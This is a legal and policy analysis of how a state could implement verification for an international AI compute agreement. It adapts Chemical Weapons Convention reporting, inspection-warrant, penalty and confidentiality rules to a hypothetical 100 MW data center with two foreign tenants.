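Suppose a host state has joined an AI agreement that has the reporting rules in Scher and colleagues' draft but not the draft's ban on large training runs. A foreign investment company owns a 100 MW data center there, including the accelerators, and a local company operates it. Tenant A, a foreign AI developer, rents 70 per cent of the capacity to train models. Tenant B, also foreign, rents the rest and runs existing models for its customers.

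The National Authority can estimate the number of accelerators before anyone files. At 1 kW each, 100 MW supplies 100,000 H100s:

100,000 kW ÷ 1 kW per H100 = 100,000 H100s

This is a rough figure. If only 80 MW reached the servers and the rest went to extra cooling and other uses, the site would hold 80,000 H100s. It might instead hold 50,000 newer chips that each used twice as much power and did three times as much work, which would match the computing power of 150,000 H100s. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16, the original 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion.

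Together, 100,000 H100s perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 1 per cent below the speed at which Aguirre would prohibit a cluster. An estimate based on power is much too imprecise to show whether the site is above or below that limit, so the authority needs the chip types and numbers from the operator.

The draft gives the state 120 days for its first register, so companies would have to file sooner. The suggested deadlines below leave the authority time to check the figures.

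| Who files | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | Type, number and serial numbers of the accelerators in each shipment; seller and buyer | Before the shipment arrives |
| Owner | Who controls the company; any sale or lease of the accelerators | Within 60 days of the law taking effect, and within 14 days of a change |
| Operator | Address, installed power, accelerators by type and serial number, network connections, and each tenant's share | Within 60 days, then every quarter; 30 days before moving chips |
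| Tenant A | A yearly forecast; each planned run above the threshold, with its purpose and estimated FLOP; the actual total afterwards | Forecast before the year begins; notice before each run; total within 14 days of its end |
| Tenant B | A statement that it only runs existing models; notice of any training above the threshold | Statement every year; notice before each run |

The National Authority would combine these filings into the national declaration and send it to the inspectorate.

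A low threshold would produce too many notices for this system. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their top speed in a low-precision format, need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. Tenant A has 70,000 H100s and would need less than two and a half minutes. Its routine experiments could pass the threshold hundreds of times a day, and neither the tenant nor the authority could handle a separate notice for each one. The British treatment of small chemical quantities suggests a remedy. Tenant A could report runs between 10²² and, say, 10²⁴ FLOP as a monthly total and file individual notices only for larger runs, each of which would take at least four hours. The agreement itself would have to allow this, because a host state cannot exempt its companies from a report that the state has promised to make.

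The authority can also check one company's filings against another's. Suppose importers have reported 104,000 accelerators delivered to the site, but the operator lists 100,000. The missing 4,000 may be spares or broken chips, which the draft treats as working until the coalition's technical body certifies their destruction. They may also be running in an undeclared building, where they would need only about 4 MW, too little for satellites to detect reliably. The authority could use its version of clause 3.2(2) to demand records from the freight company, the warehouse and the repair contractor.

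Tenant A's reports are harder to check. Suppose it declares a single run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would keep its chips busy for about 40 hours, but the operator's meters show the chips running at full power for 17 days, long enough for a run ten times as large. Wasil and colleagues note that energy figures can give an approximate number of operations but may reveal only large violations. Here the difference is large, but the meters cannot show whether the tenant trained a bigger model, repeated the run several times or spent the remaining days answering users' questions. To find out, the authority or the inspectorate would have to examine the tenant's logs and machines.

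## Granting entry to inspectors

Inspectors would have to enter a private building before they could examine Tenant A's logs and machines. Chemical weapons laws also cover entry to private buildings, and those rules would need fewer changes for a data center than the rules on what inspectors do inside.

### The entry rules in the 2010 kit

Chapter 4 of the OPCW's 2010 kit starts with a general rule that international inspections can take place anywhere under the state's jurisdiction when the treaty requires them. Without such a rule, inspectors who entered a company's land would be trespassing. The chapter also protects businesses from arbitrary visits by limiting routine inspections to facilities that have handled the relevant chemicals or expect to. The limit does not apply to challenge inspections or to investigations of alleged chemical attacks, which may take inspectors to places that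 nobody declared.

The inspectors have the powers "laid down in the Convention", so the drafter does not have to copy them out. The kit's definition of the convention includes later amendments that bind the state, which keeps the powers up to date. However, a plant manager has to read a treaty annex to find out what the inspectors may do.

The authority appoints an escort team for each inspection, which accompanies the inspectors from arrival to departure. The escorts must make sure that the inspectors follow the treaty and that the company follows national law. Suppose an inspector asks to see a storeroom and the manager replies that it is not part of the declared plant. Because the inspector cannot give orders to a private citizen and the manager cannot decide what the treaty requires of the government, the head of the escort team represents the state and can tell each of them what the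 state will accept. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security leads, hosts and escorts inspections of declared facilities, according to its *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*.

The company and its staff must cooperate before, during and after the visit. They must admit the inspectors, the escorts and, at a challenge inspection, any observer sent by the state that requested it. They must also hand over relevant records, because inspectors walking around a factory can see only what is happening that day. They must take samples or let others take them, as the state chooses, and allow photographs.

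Finally, the company must tolerate seals and continuous monitoring instruments after the inspectors leave, and it must tell the National Authority immediately about any event that might affect the monitoring. For example, it cannot wait until the next visit to report that a power cut interrupted the recordings.

The authority must notify the company "as soon as possible". The OPCW doesn't specify a number of hours, probably because the notice the government receives varies widely and can be as short as 12 hours for a challenge inspection. A challenge inspection can last 84 hours, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014).

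After that, the company is presumed to consent unless it tells the National Authority otherwise by a deadline in the notice. This prevents a manager from blocking an inspection by not responding, and it gives the authority early warning of a refusal. Some courts may not accept silence as consent to a search, so a drafter should check whether the constitution allows it.

If the company refuses, the National Authority must apply for a search warrant on behalf of the inspectors and escorts. The court must grant it if the treaty's conditions for an inspection are met, even if the company is not under suspicion. This rule is essential for sites that the OPCW has picked at random.

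An appeal against the warrant does not stop the inspection. If it did, a company could appeal to delay a 24-hour inspection and have weeks to move equipment or rewrite records. The OPCW notes that most parties also have their own national inspections, where the timing is more flexible and an appeal can suspend the visit.

### The American warrant

The US implementing act of 1998 follows the same sequence but gives the company and the judge more say, because the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. On 23 May 1978, in Marshall v. Barlow's, the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let safety inspectors enter workplaces without a warrant. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (1978) warned that the ruling might affect environmental inspections too, although the majority had tried to limit it to the facts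 of the case.

Before the United States ratified the CWC, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons Inspection Regime* (1996) that the treaty's inspections would be constitutional if, except in emergencies, the government first obtained consent or a warrant. It relied on a distinction from the Barlow's case: a warrant for an administrative inspection does not require evidence of a violation, as long as the choice of site satisfies reasonable standards set by law. A judge can therefore approve a random inspection. But in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, an article evidently written soon after the Senate voted 74 to 26 for the treaty, Rotunda (2017) still saw important Fourth Amendment objections and found it a little surprising that liberals had supported the treaty.

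The act's inspection rules, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, require the government to ask for consent, which the owner or operator may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If consent is refused for a routine inspection, officials apply for an administrative warrant, normally without the company present. Their affidavit must show, among other things, that the treaty is in force, that the site is subject to reporting and routine inspection, and that the OPCW selected it by the agreed procedure. For ordinary chemical plants, it must also show that the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year and that the visit will not take the national total above 20. If the affidavit covers everything required, the judge must promptly issue the warrant.

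A challenge inspection is harder to authorize. If the company refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, which includes evidence that someone has broken or is breaking the act. The country requesting the inspection may base its request on intelligence it will not show an American judge. The judge might then have to refuse the warrant, and the United States would fail to provide the access it had promised. No court has yet had to decide such a case.

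Congress added other limits. Unless the treaty requires it, inspectors may not see financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data. No sample may go to a laboratory outside the United States, although the treaty provides for analysis at laboratories that the OPCW designates. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, but the treaty has no such exception. A country that copied these clauses into an AI law would allow inspectors less than it had promised in the agreement.

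### The British authorization

Under section 25 of the UK's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the minister authorizes an inspection without first going to court. The authorization describes the area, states the type of inspection and names the inspectors. It lets the team use its treaty rights of access within that area, and lets any police constable help at the escort's request, with reasonable force if necessary. The minister can extend the area during the inspection, for instance if the team finds that a declared process continues in the next building.

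The occupier may demand to see a copy of the authorization but cannot challenge its validity in court until the inspection is over. The act also bars any other lawsuit that would delay it. A government certificate settles any question in court about who belonged to the inspection team. The minister may reimburse people for the cost of an inspection but does not have to.

The British procedure is faster and treats a challenge inspection much like a routine one, but a company can get a judge's opinion only after the inspectors have seen everything. This may be acceptable at a chemical plant, where inspectors mostly check quantities and equipment. At a data center, someone could copy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and no later judgment could undo that. An AI law would do better to follow the kit, with a judge on call who must decide within hours and check only whether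 the inspection fits the agreement and protects the tenant's secrets.

Most CWC members have some form of entry power. By July 2025, 118 of the 193 parties had told the OPCW that their laws fully provided for access and other inspection powers, and 12 had partial provisions. In 2013, the figures were 95 and two. The laws of 119 parties fully required operators and staff to support an inspection, and those of ten did so in part. Few of these powers are likely to have been tested by a determined refusal.

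### What inspectors would do at a data center

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections, five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include devices outside the chips that measure power use or network traffic. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not legal obstacles, so a drafter has to work out which powers each method needs.

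Counting chips is the most developed inspection task. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how the US government or accredited auditors could check that exported accelerators are where they should be. The company first sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records, and the names and credentials of the staff who will meet the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample, compare them with the records, and take photographs marked with the time and place.

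A serial number alone is weak evidence. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, inspectors were shown non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Inspectors therefore need to open servers, examine the labels and see them running. A stronger test is to have a powered-on chip identify itself with a cryptographic key built into it. An AI law should require the operator and tenant to permit these tests, since a right to "enter and observe" might not cover them.

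The inspectors should also choose the sample themselves. Suppose 4,000 of the 100,000 accelerators listed at the invented site were replicas. If the inspectors tested 100 at random, the chance of finding only genuine ones would be

0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.7 per cent

But if there were only 400 replicas, the chance that the sample included none of them would be 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67 per cent. Those 400 missing chips would be 25 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. A statute should not fix a sample size that is too small to reliably detect a breach of that limit.

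Some checks do not require entering a building, so the law should define an inspection to include them. Avellar and Grunewald discuss live video tours directed by an auditor, who can ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack to show that the video is not AI-generated. They also suggest having owners send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. Another method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a trusted server. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, but it works only once the chip is connected, and a determined owner can manipulate the delay.

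Inspectors would also read power and network records. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), methods more precise than today's meters and job logs are still in development. One would compare readings from secure power sensors with the tenant's declared work and rerun parts of that work to confirm the declaration. Another would use network taps to intercept data passing between chips and look for undeclared activity.

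The kit's clause on seals and continuous monitoring instruments is a good basis for rules on these devices but would need additions. A network tap might capture a tenant's model or its users' messages, so the law should let the operator and tenant examine the device before installation and limit what it may record. The law should also say who is liable if the device breaks an expensive training run. Cameras raise fewer of these problems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately, while most of the other methods in their survey need years of research.

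One of their suggestions would suit Tenant B, which says it only runs existing models. If the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips were very slow, each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code. The host state would need the power to make the tenant change its network, because the kit only requires companies to tolerate other people's equipment.

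Inspectors can question staff without any new technology. Baker and colleagues call interviews relatively simple and well-precedented, though their value depends on how well accomplices can lie. Chemical weapons inspectors interview staff in front of government representatives. That may be enough when the company is the likely offender, but an engineer is unlikely to accuse the host state in front of its own officials. An AI agreement could therefore allow private interviews when the state is under suspicion. The implementing law would then have to release staff from confidentiality agreements, protect them from dismissal, and specify whether they may have a lawyer or decline to incriminate themselves.

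| Question | Usable now | Still to be developed |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips there? | Visits, serial numbers, tests of running chips, cameras | Location reports from chips that resist tampering by states |
| How much computing took place? | Meter readings and job logs, which give a rough total | Secure power sensors and reliable estimates of what each kind of work should use |
| What did the chips compute? | Interviews, and reading code and logs if the tenant cooperates | Network taps, trustworthy records made by the chips, reruns in a data center that both sides trust |

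In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. A host state should therefore let its authority approve new monitoring devices by regulation, so that the state does not have to amend the statute for each one.

### How much the inspectors may see

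*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, and perhaps only randomly chosen racks within them, to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes much further, suggesting that inspectors review the code for declared training runs to look for prohibited new methods, and examine the training data for banned material such as too much AI-generated text.

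The law can provide for both by expanding access as the need increases. A routine visit would cover chips, meters and job logs. Inspectors could ask for code only if what they found did not match the declaration, and they would read it on a computer that stayed in the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes physical inspection as deployable now but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

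At a data center, the equivalent of a chemical sample might be a chip for laboratory testing or a saved copy of a partly trained model, which inspectors could use to rerun part of the training. Testing may destroy the chip, so its owner should be compensated. The model copy could be worth far more, and the American ban on sending chemical samples abroad suggests that legislators would resist letting it leave the country. Rerunning the training on a trusted computing cluster in the host state would avoid that dispute.

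### Tenants, foreign records and immune sites

The kit uses the term "inspected persons" without defining it. At a factory, the term plainly means the company that runs it. At a data center, the operator might open the building and then say it has no right to open a tenant's servers. The US act lets the government ask "the owner or the operator, occupant, or agent in charge" for consent, which leaves open whether the operator can consent for a tenant. American courts have held that a landlord cannot consent to a search of a tenant's home, and a data center tenant would presumably argue the same about its machines. An AI law should name the operator, the tenant and any reseller as inspected persons, each with duties covering what it controls.

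Even with a warrant, inspectors may find only encrypted disks. The law would need to require the tenant to provide the relevant records in readable form, and the operator to preserve what it holds until the tenant complies.

The records may also be abroad. A foreign tenant can run its machines remotely and keep the logs at its headquarters, where the host state's officials have no power of entry. The statute can require a company to produce records it controls, wherever they are. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 does this for communications providers that have to disclose data to American authorities. But the other country's law may prohibit disclosure, and a tenant caught between the two would probably obey the country where it has its staff and money. It would be safer to make tenants keep a copy of the essential logs in the data center as a condition of renting capacity. The agreement should also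 forbid its members to block disclosures to the inspectorate.

Privacy law matters most when inspectors look at training data or users' conversations, since counting chips and reading meters would reveal little about anyone except the staff. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data to international organizations as well as to foreign countries. For inspections that go beyond chips and meters, the implementing law should state what inspectors may examine and why, require them to examine it on the premises, and let them take away their findings but not the underlying data.

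Government tenants are more difficult. A ministry or an army might use the same halls as a commercial developer, and an exception like the American president's would let a state hide a prohibited training run under a defense contract. Without an exception, some governments would refuse to join. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Where a state cannot separate them, inspectors could still count the chips and measure their power without seeing the data. The agreement could then treat any computing the state declined to explain as possible training.

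If the tenant is a foreign government, it may claim immunity from the host state's courts and searches. The host state can require a written waiver of that immunity before the operator gives the tenant any capacity.

Some buildings, such as embassies, are immune because the host state has promised another state not to enter them. Under an agreement signed in 2017, Luxembourg hosts a data center for Estonia's government records and treats the premises as inviolable, much like an embassy. A draft law that Saudi Arabia published for consultation in 2025 would allow similar arrangements for other foreign governments. A new statute cannot release the host state from such a promise under international law, so a state that let AI inspectors in to comply with an AI agreement would break the earlier one. A state should list its existing promises before it joins an AI agreement, renegotiate any that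 cover large numbers of accelerators, and include an inspection clause in any new ones.

Section 27 of the British act also gives inspectors the diplomatic protections described earlier and makes their samples and approved equipment inviolable, so the host state cannot lawfully seize their evidence. The OPCW notes that its members must also make an agreement with it on privileges and immunities, but considers that this requires no legislation. A dualist state may decide that it does, as the UK evidently did.

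Inviolable equipment would be a serious worry at a data center, because a pocket-sized storage device can hold a valuable model. The solution may be to let inspectors use only devices that both sides have examined and that never leave the site. Escorts could then check everything else at the door without touching protected papers. If an inspector still stole a model, the company could not sue unless the inspectorate waived the inspector's immunity, so the host state should consider paying compensation itself.

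### Powers that already exist

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a company that provides a general-purpose AI model. If these are not enough to assess whether the company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine a company for refusing.

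These powers would help establish what a tenant has trained, which is hard to learn by entering a data center. But neither article covers operators or gives officials the right to enter a data center, count its chips or attach a device. The Commission also could not simply pass its access on to an international inspectorate, because it may use the powers only for the act's purposes. An EU member state would need a separate law to grant inspectors entry.

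A UK power of entry comes closer. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, inspectors can enter the premises of companies that run essential services and examine documents and equipment to check cyber security. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, introduced in November 2025, extends these rules to data centers. As introduced, it covers sites with at least 1 MW of computing equipment, or 10 MW if a company runs the site only for itself. Parliament may have changed these figures since, and provisions of this kind often need further regulations before they take effect.

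The regulations would cover the hypothetical 100 MW site if it were in the UK, and an official who already inspects its locks and networks would make a useful escort. But a power to check security does not authorize a search for undeclared training, and an operator could reasonably object if officials used it that way. The UK would also need new provisions for foreign inspectors, who have no status under the regulations.

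The United States can impose some requirements on foreign data centers through its export controls. Avellar and Grunewald point out that foreign data centers with "validated end user" status, which lets them receive controlled chips more easily, must keep inventory logs and report to the US government twice a year. An inspectorate could use these reports only if the United States agreed to share them.

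### When Tenant A refuses

At the invented site, Tenant A's 70,000 accelerators had run at full power for 17 days, although the tenant had declared only a training run of about 40 hours. Suppose the inspectorate now announces a visit with 120 hours' notice, the same notice an ordinary chemical plant gets, and the host state has adapted the kit's procedure. The National Authority then notifies the operator and both tenants and gives them 24 hours to object.

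The operator does not answer, so the law presumes its consent. Tenant B agrees to the visit. Tenant A refuses. It says its model is a trade secret, the logs are at its headquarters abroad, and some of the work was for its own country's defense ministry. The authority immediately orders the operator to preserve its records and Tenant A's stored data, and it applies for a warrant.

Under the kit's wording, the judge would check that the agreement allows the inspection and then grant the warrant. Tenant A could appeal, but the visit would go ahead. In the UK, a minister's authorization would be enough. Under rules like the American ones, a routine visit would need only an administrative warrant. But if the inspectorate had to treat the meter readings as grounds for a challenge inspection, the judge would need probable cause to believe that Tenant A had broken the law, which the readings alone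 might not provide. An AI law could avoid this problem by stating that a large, unexplained difference between a declaration and a meter reading is enough for a warrant.

On the fifth day, the inspectors enter with their escorts. They test a sample of Tenant A's chips, copy the meter readings and check the operator's network records to see how much data moved between the servers. They seal the storage but cannot read it without Tenant A's keys. The inspectors have confirmed that the machines are there and were in use, but they still don't know what the machines computed.

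The next step is to make Tenant A account for the time. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data center shows that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. In 17 days, or 408 hours, Tenant A used

70,000 × 408 = 28.6 million chip-hours

The declared run accounts for 2.8 million, which leaves about 25.8 million. Another run of that size would need the same amount, so Tenant A could rule one out by proving what it did with 89 per cent of the remaining time. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the earlier example required an individual notice, it would have to account for almost 99 per cent. A low threshold makes the accounting much harder, even for an honest tenant.

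The claim about defense work should not end the inquiry. If Tenant A's government waived immunity when the tenant registered, the inspectors can examine those records within any limits the waiver set. If they are not allowed to see the data, the hours stay in the unexplained total.

If Tenant A still withholds its logs and keys after a final deadline, the host state would have to act through the operator, which controls the electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutting a facility down as the last resort, since an operator can cut power to all its chips from one point. Doing that here would also stop Tenant B, which has cooperated. The law should therefore require large sites to have separate power controls for each tenant and let the authority order the operator to switch off only the 70,000 accelerators in question. The operator will want a clause protecting it from a breach-of-contract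 claim by Tenant A. Inspectors would have to return or leave cameras to make sure the machines stay off.

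## Penalizing noncompliance and protecting secrets

Switching off Tenant A's accelerators would stop its computing but would not punish the company for what it had hidden. The host state needs offences and penalties in its own law to do that. Companies also have to hand over valuable information to comply, so the state needs penalties for officials who leak it.

### The kit's penal clauses

Chapter 6 of the OPCW's *Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) has 15 clauses. The first six punish anyone who makes or possesses a chemical weapon, transports or transfers one, uses one, makes military preparations to use one, uses riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, or owns or builds a weapons factory. The next four cover forbidden production of, and trade in, scheduled chemicals. Most of these include the word "illegally", because a company with the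 right permission may do the same things lawfully.

Clause 6.11 makes it an offence to obstruct verification or enforcement. The exception described earlier, for a person who refuses consent before a court issues a warrant, is too broad. It exempts the person and not just the refusal, so a manager who refused entry and then shredded his records before the court issued a warrant could argue that clause 6.11 did not apply to him. An AI law should exempt only the refusal and make it a crime to destroy logs or tamper with monitoring equipment at any time.

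Clause 6.12 covers anyone who fails to comply with the rules on licenses, declarations, records or requests for information. In a footnote, the OPCW says this includes giving false or misleading information, although the clause itself does not mention it. A defense lawyer could argue that a company met the requirement by filing a declaration on time, even a false one, and courts tend to read criminal laws narrowly. The British act avoids this argument by making false answers a separate offence.

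Under clause 6.14, people who attempt, assist or encourage an offence face the same penalty as the main offender. The clause applies to every offence in the law, including administrative ones. An accountant who knowingly helped a plant falsify its production figures would be liable along with the plant. In an AI law, the same wording could cover a reseller that split a tenant's order among several shell companies to keep each below the reporting threshold.

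### Companies that break the law abroad

Clause 6.15 extends all these offences to the state's nationals abroad and to anyone in a foreign place under the state's control, such as a military base. By July 2025, 132 of the 193 parties had told the OPCW that their penal laws fully applied to nationals abroad, and nine had partial provisions. In 2013, 122 had such laws.

Like the treaty, the clause applies abroad only to natural persons. Even if a state defines "person" to include companies, as the OPCW advises, a company is liable only for what it does at home. Suppose a company's foreign plant makes a chemical weapon. The home state could prosecute any of its own citizens who worked on it, but not the company for what happened at the plant. If everyone there was a foreigner, the prosecutor would have to show that somebody at head office had assisted or conspired.

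This gap would be more serious for AI. A developer can direct a training run in another country from its headquarters, the staff may come from many countries, and the profits go to the company. An AI law should therefore apply to companies incorporated or headquartered in the state, at least for training that the agreement prohibits.

An AI implementing law should not extend every offence to citizens' conduct abroad. Clause 6.15 covers any "act or omission" that would be an offence at home. Read literally, the clause could make a citizen who manages a plant abroad guilty of not declaring it to his home government, even if he had properly declared it in the host country.

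### Penalties in the American and British laws

The British act allows life imprisonment for the weapons offences. In the United States, an offender faces a fine, prison for any number of years, or both. If someone is killed, the penalty is life imprisonment or death.

The American penalties for companies that resist verification are much smaller. Under the US Code, a company that refuses or impedes an inspection faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and each further day counts as a new violation. A company that fails to keep a record or submit a report faces up to $5,000 for each violation. As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements* set these maximums at $48,119 and $9,624 to account for inflation. Both violations must be willful. Anyone who commits either knowingly can also go to prison for up to a year.

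The civil procedure is fairly quick. The company has 15 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who needs to find only that a violation more likely than not occurred. In setting the fine, the judge considers how serious the violation was, whether the company has done it before, what it can afford and whether it has an internal compliance program. If the company doesn't pay, the government can sue or deduct the fine from any money it owes the company. The government can also ask a court to order the company to do what the law requires, which may be more useful than the fine.

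An AI law should punish deliberate failure to declare a data center at least as severely as refusing inspectors entry to one. It seems reasonable to punish a refused inspection more heavily than a missing record, since a refusal can hide everything at the site. But a company can hide a plant more easily by never declaring it, because routine inspectors visit only declared plants and the company may never have to refuse them entry.

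### Bond v. United States

The best-known prosecution under the American act arose from an affair and had nothing to do with arms control. *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (Rietiker, 2014) notes that the Court rarely hears cases on the subject.

Carol Anne Bond was a microbiologist from Lansdale, Pennsylvania. In 2006 her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, announced she was pregnant, and Bond discovered her husband was the father. According to the US Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States*, she stole an arsenic-based compound from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and used Amazon to order a vial of potassium dichromate, a chemical for printing photographs. Both can kill in high enough doses, but nobody disputed that Bond wanted only to give Haynes a rash.

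Between November 2006 and June 2007, Bond went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and door knob. The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time but once, when she got a minor burn on her thumb and rinsed it with water. The local police took no action, and Haynes eventually turned to the postal service. Its inspectors put up cameras and filmed Bond stealing an envelope and putting potassium dichromate in the muffler of Haynes's car.

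Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and with two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon under the law that implements the CWC. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, the court sentenced her to six years in prison.

The act's wording seemed to cover what she had done. Like the treaty, the act defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless the person intends it for a purpose that the treaty allows, such as industry, research or another peaceful use, and revenge is not an allowed purpose. The federal appeals court observed that this definition turned every kitchen cupboard in the country into a possible weapons cache, but it upheld the conviction.

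All nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to overturn the conviction on 2 June 2014, for two different reasons. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, held that the act did not apply to Bond, and did not decide whether Congress had the constitutional power to punish her. American states prosecute most ordinary crime, and the Court expects Congress to indicate clearly if it wants federal law to take over. Roberts found no clear indication in the act's broad definition of a chemical weapon, which was copied from a treaty about warfare and terrorism. He added that an ordinary speaker of English would not call Bond's chemicals a chemical weapon, and that on the government's reading a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of a serious federal crime. Pennsylvania's assault and harassment laws were enough to deal with her.

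Justice Scalia, joined on this point by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the definition clearly covered Bond. He would have held that Congress had no power to apply the law to her. He also objected that the majority had made the law unintelligible, because nobody could now tell in advance which chemicals would count as weapons, and in what circumstances.

Scalia's reading of the text is stronger, but Roberts is probably right about what Congress intended. The Congressional Research Service found that the Senate attached pages of conditions to its approval of the treaty, and none concerned the criminal penalties. The debate was about protecting businesses during inspections and whether the treaty would work. Congress then passed the implementing act near the end of a budget measure more than 900 pages long. Few members are likely to have asked how a local federal prosecutor might use the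 definition.

### Copying a treaty's definitions into criminal law

The broad definition makes sense in the treaty because it stops a government from avoiding the ban by inventing a new poison, and nobody expects the OPCW to investigate minor injuries such as a burned thumb. But in a criminal statute, the same definition is available to every prosecutor in the country, even for minor cases. If legislators respond by narrowing it, they may leave out weapons that the treaty requires them to ban. It is better to keep the treaty's definition for the prohibition and limit the most serious offences by the quantity of the chemical or the harm the offender intended. A federal country's law should also state which cases it leaves to the states or provinces, a statement the Court looked for and could not find.

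AI proposals contain equally broad definitions. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require a state to register any group of more than 16 H100 accelerators. If a legislature copied that rule and attached the same prison term to every breach, a university laboratory that bought a third server and forgot to register it would commit the same crime as a company that concealed a 100 MW data center. The law could keep the low registration threshold, use modest fines for careless breaches, and reserve prison for people who deliberately hide large amounts of computing, file false declarations or deceive inspectors.

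### The duty to keep secrets

Under clause 5.4 of the kit, the National Authority must treat information as confidential if the company that supplied it, or the company it concerns, has marked it confidential. It must do the same if disclosure could reasonably be expected to harm that company or the system for carrying out the treaty. Anyone else who receives information under the law, such as an interpreter or a laboratory, must treat all of it as confidential unless it is already public.

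The holder may disclose confidential information with the consent of the person it concerns. Without consent, the holder may disclose it only to carry out the treaty, enforce the law, or deal with a public safety emergency. Clause 6.13 makes it a crime to break these rules, with the usual blanks for the level of intent and the sentence. A conviction doesn't compensate the company whose information was disclosed, so the OPCW suggests that states also make sure the company can sue for its losses.

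American law is more specific. Under the US Code, the public cannot obtain confidential business information through freedom-of-information requests, but the government can share it with the OPCW, other member states, congressional committees and law enforcement agencies. The government must also disclose information if it decides that doing so is in the national interest, though it normally has to give the company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if the company objects. A current or former official who willfully leaks protected information can go to prison for up to five years and forfeit property. The same rules apply to the OPCW's staff, though a prosecutor would normally need the organization to waive their immunity first.

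An official who leaks a company's secrets thus faces a prison term five times as long as a manager does for refusing to let inspectors in. The heavier penalty for leaks probably helped the law to pass. The Congressional Research Service says the need to protect American industry during inspections drove the compromises that got the bill through the Senate. A plant manager has more reason to worry about a competitor learning his process than about a day of disruption, and he is more likely to cooperate if the people who see the process risk prison for passing it on.

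Most states with inspection powers have adopted something similar. By July 2025, 127 parties had told the OPCW that their laws fully protected confidential information, up from 94 in 2013, and nine had reported partial provisions, up from two. These numbers are slightly higher than those for access to facilities, perhaps because many countries already had general laws on official secrets.

### What a data center has to protect

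The most valuable secret in a data center is usually a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Code, training methods and training data are also valuable, and users' conversations may contain secrets that belong to neither the operator nor the tenant.

Even routine declarations would be sensitive. Competitors would know whom to approach if they saw a list of tenants. A tenant's forecast of its training runs could show when it plans to release its next model, and its electricity use could show whether it is on schedule. A register of accelerators, with addresses and rack maps, would help a thief or a saboteur. The second test in clause 5.4 is useful here because it would also protect details of the verification system, such as camera positions and how inspectors choose their samples, which no company would think to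 mark as confidential.

An AI law would need to change the clause in at least three ways:

- It should define a class of information, starting with weights, that officials may not copy or remove at all, because no penalty can undo a theft.
- The exception for emergencies should name who can use it and to whom they may disclose the information. An official who believed that a model was dangerous might otherwise feel free to publish details that made it easier to copy.
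- A company's own marking should not settle the matter. Under the kit, a tenant could stamp every page it handed over, including the pages that proved a violation. The law should state that the name of an offender, the nature of the breach and the penalty become public once the decision is final.

### Fines for the 100 MW site

The American fines were designed for chemical plants and would hardly register at a large data center. Suppose Tenant A pays $2 an hour for each of its 70,000 accelerators. Its rent is then

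70,000 × $2 × 24 = $3.36 million a day

The maximum US penalty for refusing an inspection, $48,119 a day, equals about 21 minutes of that rent, and the maximum for a missing record equals about four minutes. A fixed penalty also loses value over time unless the government keeps raising it, as the US has done.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The percentage sets the limit only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked*, interprets turnover as that of the whole corporate group. This interpretation matters in a host state, where the local company may be a subsidiary with little income of its own.

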